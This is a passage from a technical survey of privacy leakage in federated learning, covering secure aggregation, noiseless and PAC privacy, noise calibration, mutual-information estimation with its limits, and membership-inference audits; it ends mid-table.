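| Gaussian weights, water-filling | 13.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Plain average of all records, equal noise | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The plain average also has a smaller $\epsilon$ for the same $\sigma^2$, because its covariance stays the same when a record changes. It requires no extra gradients, since Gaussian weights already involve every record.

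The experimental results are consistent with this. Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr trained a linear model and a small convolutional network on handwritten digits with 50 clients and $\delta=0.0001$. They compared accuracy at equal privacy and did not report how much noise was saved. Water-filling with Gaussian weights was significantly more accurate than ordinary batches with equal noise, but the plain average with equal noise was more accurate than both. The saving therefore exists only relative to a noisier method. Ordinary batches still require the least computation, because they need only a few gradients per step.

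Water-filling also takes a lot of computation, since each client has to decompose a matrix with as many rows as the model has parameters. Splitting the parameters into $k$ groups and treating each group separately reduces this work by a factor of $k^2$. The split can void the guarantee, although Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr state that it does not affect $\epsilon$. Suppose a model has two parameters and every gradient changes both by the same amount. Treated separately, each parameter may vary enough to need no noise, but the difference between them never varies. A new record that moved the two parameters in opposite directions would be exposed. Drawing separate random weights for each group would avoid this. Even with the split, Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr describe the method as apparently impractical and leave a version that needs less computation to future work.

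### Attacking the sum directly

*Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting more favorable to masking, because it counts the other clients' whole updates as random noise. The paper treats secure aggregation as a local DP mechanism, meaning one that protects a client's update from the server. The input is one client's update and the output is the sum. For a given $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, the DP inequality must hold for every pair of updates the client might send.

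Their attack applies the earlier two-candidate test to the sum from a single round. They then use its error rates to audit the guarantee. If the server wrongly picks the first update with probability $a$ and wrongly picks the second with probability $b$, then

$$\epsilon\ge\ln\frac{1-\delta-b}{a}.$$

A test with false positive and false negative rates of 1.2% rules out any $\epsilon$ below 4.4. Ngo and colleagues found that secure aggregation provided only weak privacy, even in a single round. They attribute this to the high dimension of the updates and conclude that systems need further protection, such as added noise.

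For Gaussian updates, one can calculate the effect of dimension exactly. If $\Delta$ is again the distance between the two candidates relative to the mask, the smallest possible $\epsilon$ for that pair solves

$$\delta=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2}-\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta}\right)-e^{\epsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2}-\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta}\right).$$

The table gives the solution for two typical updates that vary in 1,000 directions, with $\delta=0.00001$.

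| Clients | Smallest $\epsilon$ for a typical pair |
|---|---|
| 100 | 28.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 |

The important quantity is the ratio of clients to directions, as in the condition $N\gg d^*$. The figures in the table are lower limits for a local DP claim, which must also cover unusual updates. If two updates can be arbitrarily far apart, no finite $\epsilon$ is valid for all pairs.

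Single records are easier to hide than whole updates. If the candidates differ in only one of the 32 records in the client's batch, and the server knows the other 31, $\epsilon$ for 100 clients falls from 28.6 to 3.4. This figure is for one round and assumes that every client draws fresh, independent records with Gaussian gradients.

*Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, also warns that secure aggregation alone does not guarantee that the final model is private. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) combines data from several institutions through secure aggregation, then uses an attack to measure what the result reveals about donors. The attack checks how closely a person's data fit the released low-dimensional pattern, because data that shaped the pattern tend to fit it better than other people's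 data.

### Privacy definitions without added noise

The case for natural randomness is much stronger when the release is a single number. Bhaskar, Bhowmick and colleagues (2011), in *Noiseless Database Privacy*, define a version of DP for exact answers. A query $f$ on a database $T$ is $\epsilon$-noiseless private if

$$\Pr[f(T)\in A\mid t_i=a,\,Z]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[f(T)\in A\mid t_i=a',\,Z]$$

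for every entry $t_i$, every two values $a$ and $a'$ and every set $A$ of answers. The probability comes from the distribution of the data, and $Z$ is what the attacker already knows. For instance, whether the number of heads in many fair coin tosses is odd or even satisfies this with $\epsilon=0$ if the attacker knows none of the tosses. No finite $\epsilon$ satisfies ordinary DP with $\delta=0$ here, because changing one toss always changes the answer.

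Bhaskar and colleagues argue that noise makes some uses impossible. In a financial audit, for example, noisy answers may not add up, and the auditor could mistake the discrepancy for fraud. Noiseless privacy requires an analysis beforehand but no change to the system that answers queries. They suggest adding noise only when that analysis finds too little randomness in the data.

For an election, the analysis can be convincing. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* describes an attacker who knows all but 1% of the votes in a referendum, which leaves 100,000 unknown. If those votes are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, a total of $s$ yes votes among them is $s/(100{,}000-s)$ times as likely if a particular one of these voters voted yes as if that person voted no. The probability that this ratio differs from 1 by more than 3% is below 0.00001, so the exact result satisfies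 the noiseless definition with $\epsilon$ of about 0.03 and a tiny $\delta$. *Statistical Privacy* (2025) derives formulas for $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ for such counts, including for attackers who know some of the entries.

The early guarantees for sums of real numbers were much weaker. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that $\epsilon$ shrinks like $\ln n/n^{1/6}$ and $\delta$ like $1/\sqrt n$, with unspecified constants. Ignoring those constants, the bounds for a million people are about $\epsilon=1.4$ and $\delta=0.001$, which is a thousand times $1/n$. If the attacker knows a fraction of the entries, only the rest count towards $n$.

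*Coupled-Worlds Privacy* (Bassily, Groce and colleagues, 2013) improves on this with a $\delta$ that, for any fixed $\epsilon$, shrinks exponentially with $n$ if the entries are independent, share the same bounded range and have a density that is nowhere close to zero there. Its definition, distributional differential privacy, compares the release with what someone could have produced without the person's record. Findings about people in general are therefore not a breach under this definition, as under ordinary DP, whereas they can be under noiseless privacy.

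They also show that one can publish an exact table of counts if small counts are removed and the attacker is uncertain about the sample size. The cutoff grows like $\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$, which gives about 12 people times an unspecified constant at $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$. In the typed-words example, such a cutoff would remove the words that identify someone, because few other people typed them.

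### From one number to a training run

Training releases thousands or millions of sums in every round. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that noiseless privacy often fails when someone asks several questions about the same data, because two exact answers can isolate one person. For independent Gaussian entries, they allow about $n^{1/5}$ weighted sums (about 15 for a million people), provided that the sums overlap little.

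More queries are possible if the data change between them. The guarantees for separate answers can be added together if each answer stays private even from someone who knows all the reused entries. Bhaskar and colleagues give the example of a yearly salary survey at a firm where 5% of the staff leave each year. With 1,000 employees, the salaries of the 50 newcomers would have to mask everyone's. Federated clients that train on the same photos every round may supply no fresh data.

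*Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (2026) removes the need for fresh data by splitting the entries at random into parts and using different parts for different queries. It proves bounds on how much privacy and accuracy this loses. In training, a comparable approach would give each round its own group of clients. With 10,000 clients and 100 rounds, each update would have only 99 others to mask it.

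The assumption that attackers won't insert data on a large scale is also harder to defend in federated learning. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* distinguishes attackers who know some of the data from attackers who can insert data, and describes large-scale insertion as unlikely in censuses, phone polls and elections. Creating fake phones in a training system may be much easier than creating fake voters, and updates from fake phones don't help mask a real participant's update.

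### Sharing the noise among clients

Natural randomness can still reduce how much noise a system must add. *Towards Extending Noiseless Privacy* (2016) combines the attacker's uncertainty about the data with a smaller amount of Laplace noise and gives explicit values for the privacy parameters. This approach resembles water-filling and also depends on assumptions about the data.

*SoK* (2026), an overview of methods that combine cryptographic training with DP, describes a more dependable approach, in which each client adds a small amount of random noise before secure aggregation. One client's noise alone is too weak to provide DP, but the total is strong enough. Rounding and the errors of some cryptographic methods can supply part of this noise. The protection comes from randomness in the procedure, so unlike masking, it does not require other people's data to vary.

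Colluding clients can subtract their own noise from the total, so the others have to add more. If the sum needs a noise variance of $s^2$ and up to $t$ of $N$ clients may collude, each client should add noise with variance $s^2/(N-t)$. With 100 clients and up to 50 colluders, this doubles the variance each client adds, so the sum has twice the noise variance it needs if nobody colludes.

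## Add noise to meet a leakage budget, and count the cost in accuracy

Xiao and Devadas use simulation to choose how much noise to add when the clients' own variation is too weak to hide an update. Their framework, PAC privacy, is named after "probably approximately correct" learning theory. It treats the computation as a black box, so it doesn't need a proven bound on how far one record can move the result. DP does need one, and nobody has found a tight bound for ordinary neural network training.

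### The procedure

Let $X$ be the whole dataset and $M(X)$ the result of the computation, a vector with $d$ coordinates. The simplest version requires the same data to give the same result every time, which a training program does once its operator fixes the random seed. The operator then takes these steps:

1. Choose a distribution over possible datasets and a budget of $b$ nats. A common choice starts from a pool of records and includes each one with probability 1/2.
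2. Draw many datasets from this distribution and run the computation on each.
3. Compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma_M$ of the results.
4. Choose a covariance matrix $\Sigma_B$ for Gaussian noise that brings the bound below down to $b$.
5. Draw the real dataset from the same distribution, run the computation on it, and release the result plus noise.

With $I_d$ as the identity matrix and $B$ as the noise, the bound is

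$$I(X;M(X)+B)\le\tfrac12\ln\det\!\big(I_d+\Sigma_M\Sigma_B^{-1}\big).$$

The proof uses the same steps as the proof for a single sum. The leakage is $h(M(X)+B)-h(B)$, and the first term is at most the entropy of a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma_M+\Sigma_B$. Subtracting the two Gaussian entropies gives the formula, whatever the shape of the distribution of $M(X)$.

Without noise, the release can leak everything. If every subset of a 1,000-record pool has a different average, the exact average identifies the subset and leaks 1,000 bits.

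### Dividing the noise among directions

Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ be the variances of the result in its principal directions (the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_M$), and let $s_j$ be the noise variance in direction $j$. Since $\ln(1+x)\le x$, the bound is at most $\frac12\sum_j\lambda_j/s_j$. The task is then to minimise the total noise $\sum_j s_j$ while keeping $\sum_j\lambda_j/s_j\le 2b$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

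$$\Big(\sum_j\sqrt{\lambda_j}\Big)^2\le\Big(\sum_j s_j\Big)\Big(\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j}{s_j}\Big)\le 2b\sum_j s_j,$$

so the total noise is at least $\big(\sum_j\sqrt{\lambda_j}\big)^2/(2b)$. It reaches this minimum when

$$s_j=\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_j}\,\sum_l\sqrt{\lambda_l}}{2b}.$$

Suppose the variances are 9, 4, 1 and 0, and the budget is 0.5 nats. The square roots add up to 6, so the noise variances are 18, 12, 6 and 0, for a total of 36. Equal noise in all four directions would total 56 under the same simplified bound. The unequal noise uses only 0.42 nats of the budget under the exact log-determinant formula, and minimising the noise under that formula lowers the total from 36 to 29.5. The relative difference almost disappears at small budgets.

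Water-filling adds noise where the updates vary least, whereas PAC privacy adds it where the result varies most, because that variation reveals the dataset. If a model has a million parameters but its result varies in only ten directions, PAC privacy needs noise only in those ten. Gaussian noise that has to work for every data distribution and every computation can't be limited in this way. Xiao and Devadas prove that if results in $d$ dimensions can have any length up to $r$, such noise must have a typical length of at least the order of $r\sqrt{d/b}$ for small budgets $b$.

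### Confidence in the estimated covariance

The simulations give only an estimate of $\Sigma_M$, and an underestimate leads to too little noise. Xiao and Devadas therefore add a safety margin to the estimated variances. They prove that, for results of bounded length, the leakage stays within the budget with confidence $1-\gamma$ after enough runs. The required number of runs grows in proportion to $d$, but it also depends on a universal constant whose value they don't give. If the largest variances are too close together for the simulations to separate their directions reliably, the algorithm adds equal noise in every direction instead.

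A second algorithm has an explicit formula for the number of runs it needs, and it also handles randomised computations. It draws pairs of independent datasets, averages the squared distance between their results, and adds equal noise in every direction. It needs $8r^4\ln(1/\gamma)/c^2$ pairs for confidence $1-\gamma$, where $r$ is the maximum length of a result and $c$ is a safety margin on the average squared distance. With $r=1$, $c=0.01$ and 99.9% confidence, that is about 553,000 pairs. For a computation without randomness, this algorithm adds at least twice the total noise variance that the direction-by-direction method needs.

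The confidence level applies to the simulations and is not the probability that a particular client is safe. With $\gamma=0.001$, one calibration in a thousand may use too little noise, and every release that relies on that calibration may exceed the budget. Running more simulations does not correct a wrong choice of data distribution in step 1.

### From the whole dataset to one client

The budget covers the whole dataset, so it also caps the leakage about any one entry, but that cap is usually far too high. Xiao and Devadas tighten it when the entries are drawn independently from one distribution and the computation ignores their order. In their example with 100 possible values per person and a budget of one nat, this lowers the cap on the attacker's success from 36% to 17% for a dataset of 10 people, and to 6% for 50 people.

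The chain rule gives a stronger result with less work. For independent entries,

$$\sum_{i=1}^n I(X_i;Y)\le I(X;Y)\le b,$$

where $Y$ is the release. If the entries also have the same distribution and the computation ignores their order, all the terms on the left are equal, so each is at most $b/n$. The caps in the example then fall to about 8% for 10 people and 4% for 50. If the entries have different distributions, $b/n$ limits only the average, and an unusual client can leak more.

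### What a noisy average costs

For Gaussian updates, we can calculate the noise for one client's protection exactly. Suppose $n$ clients send independent updates with variance 1 in each of $d$ directions, and the server receives their average plus Gaussian noise. The average has variance $1/n$ in each direction, called the sampling variance. Let the noise variance be $k$ times as large. Someone who knows client $i$'s update still faces a variance of $(n-1)/n^2+k/n$ in each direction, so the leakage about that update is

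$$\frac d2\ln\frac{\frac1n+\frac kn}{\frac{n-1}{n^2}+\frac kn}=-\frac d2\ln\left(1-\frac{1}{n(1+k)}\right).$$

Setting this equal to $b$ and solving for $k$ gives

$$1+k=\frac{1}{n\,(1-e^{-2b/d})}\approx\frac{d}{2nb}.$$

With 100 clients, 1,000 directions and a budget of 0.01 nats per client, $1+k$ is 500, so the noise variance must be 499 times the sampling variance, or 4.99 in each direction. The released average then has a variance of 5 in each direction, which makes it a less accurate estimate of the population mean than a single client's exact update, which has a variance of 1.

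The variance of the sum, including noise, must be about $d/(2b) = 50{,}000$ times the variance of one update. Each client contributes the variance of one update, and noise has to supply the rest. The table applies this requirement to larger groups with the same $d$ and $b$.

| Clients | Noise variance ÷ sampling variance | Clients whose exact average would be equally accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 499 | 0.2 |
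| 1,000 | 49 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 2,000 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

Xiao and Devadas use the Gaussian average to show how much noise a whole-dataset bound can waste. Keeping the leakage about all 100 updates together below 0.01 nats requires noise of about 50,000 times the sampling variance. But much of the waste comes from applying one client's budget to the whole dataset. By the chain rule, a whole-dataset budget of 1 nat already guarantees 0.01 nats per client, and it requires noise of 499.5 times the sampling variance, almost exactly the optimum. The whole-dataset method still wastes noise when the other clients' updates nearly hide each client's update without it. If the budget is the 5.03 nats per client that the exact average leaks, no noise is necessary, but the whole-dataset method adds 0.58 times the sampling variance.

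When noise dominates, stronger guarantees require little extra noise. Limiting the leakage to 0.01 nats takes a noise variance of 499 times the sampling variance, or 500 times if the observer knows the other 99 updates. If the clients also clip their updates to the typical length of $\sqrt{1000}$, the larger amount of noise satisfies zero-concentrated DP with $\rho=0.04$, which implies $\epsilon=1.4$ at $\delta=0.00001$. A mutual-information budget therefore saves little noise compared with DP when the group is small and its updates vary evenly in many directions.

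### Where simulation saves noise

The savings are much larger when the results vary mainly in a few directions. Xiao and Devadas took the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, included each with probability 1/2, and released the average image, which has 3,072 pixel values. For a budget of 1 nat on the whole selection, the direction-by-direction method required noise with an average length of 0.28, and the method based on pairs of datasets required 3.94. A bound for arbitrary images required 17.7, 63 times the first figure, because it must cover any image with pixel values between 0 and 1.

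The larger noise also provides more protection because it satisfies zero-concentrated DP with $\rho=1/60{,}000$, or about $\epsilon=0.03$ at $\delta=0.00001$, for every possible image. The smaller noise limits only the average leakage for this particular pool.

They also trained a small network with 24,790 parameters on half of the 70,000 handwritten digits in MNIST. Adding noise with an average length of 3.7 to the final parameters met a budget of 1 nat and lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 93.5%. The number of training runs the theorem requires grows with the number of parameters, so reaching a rigorous confidence level for a much larger network could be impractical.

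Calibrating noise to the variance has a weakness when the most revealing outcomes are rare. In the example of the disease that affects one person in 1,000, a result coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no has a variance of about 0.001, so a budget of 0.01 nats requires noise with a standard deviation of only 0.22. A released value of 1 then raises the probability that the client has the disease from 0.1% to 96%. Using $\rho$ to limit the leakage to 0.01 nats would require Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 7.1. The mutual-information guarantee holds in both cases, but the smaller noise gives almost no protection to people who have the disease.

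### Slack in the Gaussian bound

Zhang and Vorobeychik show how much the log-determinant formula overstates the leakage. The excess is the divergence between the actual distribution of the noisy result and a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, so it is zero only if the noisy result is Gaussian. For example, suppose the result before noise is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. With noise variance 0.01, the formula gives 2.31 nats, although the result contains only 0.69 nats of information. With noise variance 1, the formula gives 0.347 nats, and the true leakage is 0.337. The excess is therefore usually minor at the small budgets that membership claims require, unless rare values account for most of the variance.

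Two proposed methods estimate the excess from samples without overestimating it. One trains a function to tell the actual results from Gaussian ones, and includes a margin for sampling error. The other compares the two distributions along many one-dimensional projections. The operator can subtract the estimate from the leakage counted against the budget, which leaves more of the budget for later releases.

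Raising the nominal budget for a given computation cannot reduce the leakage. A larger budget reduces the noise in every direction, and anyone can turn the less noisy release into the noisier one by adding more noise. By the data-processing inequality, the noisier release cannot leak more. Their warning that a larger budget could sometimes leak less applies only to comparisons between different computations, which can leak different amounts at the same nominal budget.

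Their main proposal, Residual-PAC privacy, sets a target for the uncertainty about the data that remains after the release, $H(X\mid Y)$. An algorithm trains a decoder to infer the data from noisy results and adjusts the noise until the decoder's average log-loss matches the target. They report a better balance of privacy and accuracy than with the Gaussian formula or DP. However, an imperfect decoder's log-loss is higher than the true remaining uncertainty, so a weak decoder makes the release look safer than it is, whereas an error in the Gaussian formula only adds unnecessary noise.

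### Many answers from one secret dataset

An operator who answers several questions has to divide the leakage budget among them. Xiao and Devadas write that adding the separate leakages does not generally give a valid bound when the computations share a dataset, even if their randomness is independent. The sum is valid for questions fixed in advance, by the earlier rule for releases that are independent given the secret. Even then, analysing the answers together can reduce the noise needed. In an example with hospital records, calibrating two sets of averages separately at 0.5 nats each required noise with a combined length of 7.32, while analysing them jointly at 1 nat required 4.57.

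Noise is harder to calibrate when questions can depend on earlier answers. Suppose the secret is one of 128 equally likely datasets, and earlier answers have narrowed the choice to two. The attacker now asks for a number that is 1 for one of those two and 0 for every other dataset. The variance of that number is 0.0078 under the original distribution but 0.25 for this attacker. If the leakage budget is small, noise calibrated to the original distribution would let the answer leak about 32 times the budget.

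In their work on private prediction, Zhu and colleagues solve this problem by having the operator track what the attacker could have inferred. After each answer, the operator uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every possible dataset, then calibrates the noise in the next answer to the new probabilities. Each answer then leaks at most $b$ nats given the earlier ones, so $T$ answers leak at most $Tb$ nats, even if the attacker chooses every question strategically.

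An operator can use this method to answer queries to a classifier. The operator creates 128 random subsets of a pool so that each record is in exactly 64 of them, trains a model on each subset, and secretly picks one model to answer. The operator then represents that model's predicted class as a vector with a single 1, adds the noise, and publishes the class with the largest value. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

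| Task | All records, no noise | Half the records, no noise | $b=2^{-8}$ nats | $b=2^{-32}$ nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (US census) | 87.4 | 87.2 | 86.7 | 85.8 |
| Photos, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 97.4 | 95.8 | 93.5 | 87.8 |
| Photos, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 84.0 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 56.1 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 87.1 | 85.1 | 84.5 | 69.1 |

With a leakage budget of $b=2^{-32}$ nats per answer, a million answers leak at most 0.00023 nats in total, which limits the success rate of membership inference to 51.08%. With $b=2^{-8}$, the limit is 54.4% after one answer and 91% after a hundred.

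Accuracy hardly changes between $2^{-16}$ and $2^{-32}$, even though the budget shrinks by a factor of 65,536, because accuracy at tiny budgets depends mainly on how often all 128 models agree. When they do, the answer has no variance and needs no noise. If even one model disagrees at the start, a budget of $2^{-32}$ requires noise with a standard deviation in the thousands, and the answer is practically a random choice among the classes that some model predicted.

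The guarantee hides which subset trained the model, but not what the whole pool has in common. If a client has ten records that reveal the same fact, there is about an 88% chance that every subset contains at least one of them. All 128 models could then learn the fact and reveal it in a unanimous, noiseless answer. For the guarantee to cover clients, the operator must include or exclude each client's records together.

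The answers can also train a public model that anyone may query without limit. For CIFAR-10, the operator labelled 210,000 public images and kept only those whose noisy answer statistically ruled out every other class, about 84,000 on average. A model trained on them reached 91.9% accuracy, with membership inference success capped at 50.49%. Zhu and colleagues cite 94.7% accuracy for DP training with access to public images at $\epsilon=1$. That DP guarantee caps membership inference success at 73.1%, but it protects against changes to any record.

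### Accuracy that forces leakage

Better noise calibration cannot entirely remove the loss of accuracy, because some accurate results must carry information about the data. *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, 2026) cites a 2021 result by Brown and colleagues that, on some natural prediction problems, accurate models must encode much of their training data. This result concerns the training data as a whole and doesn't determine the leakage about one participant, since a large total can consist of a little information about each of many people.

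Yueksel's own theorem applies to individual training points. For each of $n$ pairs of candidate points, a fair coin decides which one goes into training, and an observer sees only the difference between the model's errors on the two. The models are linear predictors of bounded size with a smooth convex loss, such as the logistic loss, and the data have at least 32 dimensions per training point. If a training method is accurate on every distribution in a certain family while using close to the fewest points possible, then on at least one of those distributions the differences reveal on the order of $n$ bits about the $n$ coin tosses. The sum of what each difference reveals alone is also on the order of $n$ bits, so the result applies to the average participant as well as the whole dataset.

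The guaranteed leakage is small; in one case that Yueksel works out, the lower bound is about 0.0004 bits per pair. But the simplest method in this class, whose model is the average of the training points, can leak far more. For data centred at zero, the difference caused by the coin toss is about $\sqrt{d/(2n)}$ standard deviations from zero. With 32 dimensions per training point, that is 4 standard deviations, so the observer almost always identifies the trained-on candidate. This is the same test that succeeded against the sum of 100 updates, and it weakens in the same way when participants far outnumber dimensions.

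Adding noise to the differences helps only once the noise is larger than the model's permitted excess error $\varepsilon$. With noise of standard deviation $\tau$, the worst-case leakage is of order $n/(1+(\tau/\varepsilon)^2)$ bits. The theorem also requires the program to be accurate across the whole family of distributions, because for a single known distribution it could ignore the data and always output the best model, which would leak nothing.

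For a released count, Fitzsimons (2026), in *Better Privacy Guarantees for Larger Groups*, converts estimation error directly into information. If $J$ is a whole number and an estimate computed from the release $Y$ is off by $D$ on average, then

$$I(J;Y)\ge H(J)-\ln\!\big(2e(D+\tfrac14)\big).$$

The proof adds an independent random number between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ to $J$. This makes $J$ continuous without changing the mutual information and raises the average error by at most $\tfrac14$. The Laplace distribution has the most entropy of any distribution with a given average absolute error, so the average error limits the uncertainty about $J$ that can remain after seeing the estimate. If a count is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 999, an estimate that is off by 10 on average must reveal at least 2.9 nats about it.

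Those nats measure information about the group's count, and the release may reveal almost nothing about a member whose data the others mask. To get a result for individuals, Fitzsimons uses the fact that zero-concentrated DP with parameter $\rho$ per person limits the information about the count to $\rho$ times the count's variance. With 91 equally likely counts and an average error of 10, $\rho$ must therefore be at least 0.0007. Gaussian noise with that average error has $\rho=0.0032$, so no method with the same error could lower $\rho$ by more than a factor of about 4.5.

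Many uses of a count need only a given relative error, which allows stronger protection for members of larger groups. Fitzsimons adds Gaussian noise to the logarithm of the count, so the error grows with the group's size. With an average relative error of at most 10%, $\rho$ is about 0.013 for each member of a group of 100 and 0.00013 in a group of 1,000. For a fixed relative error below 100%, no method can make $\rho$ fall faster than the inverse square of the group's size.

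## Test the bound by estimation and by attack

A leakage bound can fail because the proof or the software contains a mistake, or because real updates do not vary as the proof assumes. One test is to simulate many rounds and estimate the mutual information from the results. Another is to attack the release and calculate how much information the attack's success requires. In principle, both tests approach the true leakage from below, so they can refute an upper bound but not prove it.

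### Neural estimation

Elkordy and colleagues tested their theorem in 2022 with the mutual information neural estimator (MINE). It relies on an inequality that holds for any bounded function $T$ of a secret $X$ and a release $Y$:

$$I(X;Y)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[T(X,Y)\big]-\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{T(X,Y')}\big].$$

Here $Y'$ is a release from an unrelated run, so it is independent of $X$. MINE trains a neural network $T$, called the critic, to maximize the right side. The ideal critic outputs the logarithm of how many times more often a pair occurs together than it would by chance, which makes the two sides equal.

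A weaker critic recovers less information. If the released estimate is the total of three fair coin tosses, the ideal critic recovers the full 0.311 bits about one person's toss, but a critic that checks only whether that toss agrees with the majority recovers at most 0.189 bits.

### The measurements by Elkordy and colleagues

Each of 50 clients held an equal share of the data, either 1,200 MNIST digits or 1,000 CIFAR-10 photos. Between 2 and 50 clients took part in a round. The largest models were networks with 89,610 parameters for MNIST and 82,554 for CIFAR-10.

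Elkordy and colleagues sampled one round of FedSGD repeatedly. Each time, every client shuffled its images, took a batch and computed an update from the current model. Each repetition produced one pair, the target client's update and the sum of all updates. They trained the critic, which had two hidden layers of 100 units, on these pairs for 1,000 steps. They do not report how many pairs they used.

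With batches of 32 and more than 20 clients, the estimated leakage fell below 2% of the batch's entropy for MNIST and below 5% for CIFAR-10. Leakage rose more slowly than the number of parameters. It also fell with more clients when their data differed, for example when each client held characters written by a different person. On MNIST, a reconstruction attack on the sum recovered worse images as clients joined, and image quality declined at about the same rate as the estimated leakage.

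### What the percentages hide

Elkordy and colleagues put the entropy of one CIFAR-10 photo at 1,403 bits, so a batch of 32 has 44,896 bits. Five percent of that is 2,245 bits, which is more than the entropy of one photo, so a leakage of "under 5%" could include everything about one image in the batch. A membership claim requires far less leakage, well below one nat (1.44 bits).

Dividing by the batch's entropy also makes larger batches look safer. With more than 20 clients, the reported leakage for CIFAR-10 fell from about 12% with batches of 16 to less than 1% with batches of 256. But 12% of the smaller batch's entropy is 2,694 bits, which is 0.75% of the larger batch's entropy. The reported fall is therefore consistent with no reduction in leaked bits, which is what the Gaussian formula predicts.

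For FedAvg, the estimates fell below 0.1% with more than 20 clients because the leakage was divided by the entropy of the client's entire dataset. For 1,000 photos, 0.1% is 1,403 bits, which is again the entropy of one whole photo. Elkordy and colleagues note that the two methods leaked a comparable number of bits.

### Estimates above the possible maximum

Some of these estimates are too high to be correct. Each client drew its batches from a fixed set of images. There are about $2^{115}$ ways to choose 16 photos from 1,000, so once the model and the photos are fixed, a client's update has at most 115 bits of entropy, and no release can reveal more than that about the update. The estimate of 2,694 bits is 23 times this maximum. For MNIST with batches of 16, the estimate of about 4% is 363 bits, three times the maximum of 119.

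MINE can overestimate mutual information even though it is based on a lower bound, because the bound holds for true averages and MINE averages over the same samples that trained the critic. Suppose a critic gives every true pair a score of 1,000 and every mismatched pair in the sample a score of 0. The estimate is then 1,000 nats. But if one in a million mismatched pairs outside the sample would also score 1,000, the second term is really about 986, and the true lower bound is only about 14 nats.

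The fall in leakage as clients join is doubtful too. With exact arithmetic, different selections of photos almost always give different sums, so someone who knew every client's 1,000 photos and had unlimited computing power could work out each client's batch from the sum. Because the simulation keeps those photos fixed, the true leakage is close to the maximum for any number of clients. The estimates probably fall because the pattern becomes harder for the critic to detect. That may reflect the difficulty of a practical attack, but it does not measure mutual information.

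A further experiment, with very little added noise (a DP parameter $\epsilon$ of 5,000), is another reason for caution. Going from 2 to 1,000 clients reduced the estimate from 0.234% to 0.046%, a factor of five, while the masking term falls by a factor of about 690.

The entropies of 567 bits per digit and 1,403 bits per photo are also MINE estimates, so the numerator and denominator of each percentage are both uncertain.

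### How much a sample can certify

Better training would not fully solve the problem. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that computes a lower bound from $n$ samples and is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. They prove that, with probability at least 96%, the method reports no more than

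$$2\ln n+5$$

nats, however large the true value is.

The proof uses the fact that a sample reveals little about rare values. It starts with a distribution that has a huge number of possible values and replaces the rarest ones with roughly $n^2$ equally likely values. A sample of size $n$ will usually contain no repeats among these, so it looks like a sample from the original distribution. But the new distribution has an entropy of only about $2\ln n$ nats, and its mutual information with any other variable can be no higher. A method that must be correct for both distributions therefore has to report the lower figure.

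With 10,000 samples, the limit is 23.4 nats, or 34 bits. Certifying 2,245 bits would take about $10^{337}$ samples. The 2018 paper that introduced MINE claimed that far smaller samples were enough, but McAllester and Stratos found that its proof uses a standard inequality incorrectly.

They also compared estimators on 128-dimensional Gaussian data, where the true mutual information was known to be 106.3 nats. MINE gave 34.6 nats, even though they used the true value to choose its settings. Their own method models the distribution of one variable with and without knowledge of the other, then takes the difference between the two entropies. It gave 104.2 nats with a Gaussian model. But each entropy estimate tends to be too high, so the difference can be too high or too low.

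Samples alone are not enough to certify an upper bound on leakage. For independent updates, the leakage is the entropy of the full sum minus the entropy of the other clients' sum. An upper bound therefore needs a guaranteed minimum for the second entropy, and no method can guarantee a large minimum from samples without assumptions about the distribution.

### Cases with a known answer

An estimator should first pass tests where the mutual information is known from theory. Its estimate should be about zero on mismatched pairs and should match the formula on simulated Gaussian updates with the same number of clients and dimensions as the real system. Evaluating the critic on held-out runs removes the most obvious source of overestimates.

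Ji and colleagues tested their ranking of centralised and decentralised training on 1,000 samples of one-dimensional Gaussian gradients, using an estimator without a neural network. The ranking matched their theory for 10 to 50 participants. The test is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because they divided every estimate by the leakage from seeing the gradient itself, which is infinite for a continuous variable. The sample was also small. With 50 participants and secure aggregation, the true leakage is 0.015 bits, and even an estimator designed for Gaussian data would have a standard error of about 0.007 bits.

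A proof can supply the lower bound instead. In *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?*, Yu, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) consider participants who compute an exact maximum or median by exchanging messages that an eavesdropper can read. They prove that the eavesdropper always learns who holds the maximum, or who is above and below the median. Every correct protocol therefore leaks at least this much, and the leakage they measured for their own protocols matched this minimum.

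### From an attack to a lower bound

An attack's success can also prove a minimum leakage. If a secret bit $B$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and an attacker who sees the release $Y$ guesses it wrongly with probability $p$, then

$$I(B;Y)\ge 1-h(p)$$

bits, where $h(p)$ is the entropy in bits of a yes/no variable with probability $p$. This is Fano's inequality read in the other direction. For the three coin tosses, the best guess is right 75% of the time, which proves a leakage of 0.189 bits. The true figure of 0.311 is higher because a plain guess discards the difference between a total of 2, which only suggests heads, and a total of 3, which proves it.

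The inequality also works for the earlier test between two candidate updates. The table shows the inequality applied to one sum of Gaussian updates that vary in 1,000 directions.

| Clients | Exact leakage, bits | Accuracy of the best two-candidate test | Leakage proved by the test, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.25 | 98.8% | 0.90 |
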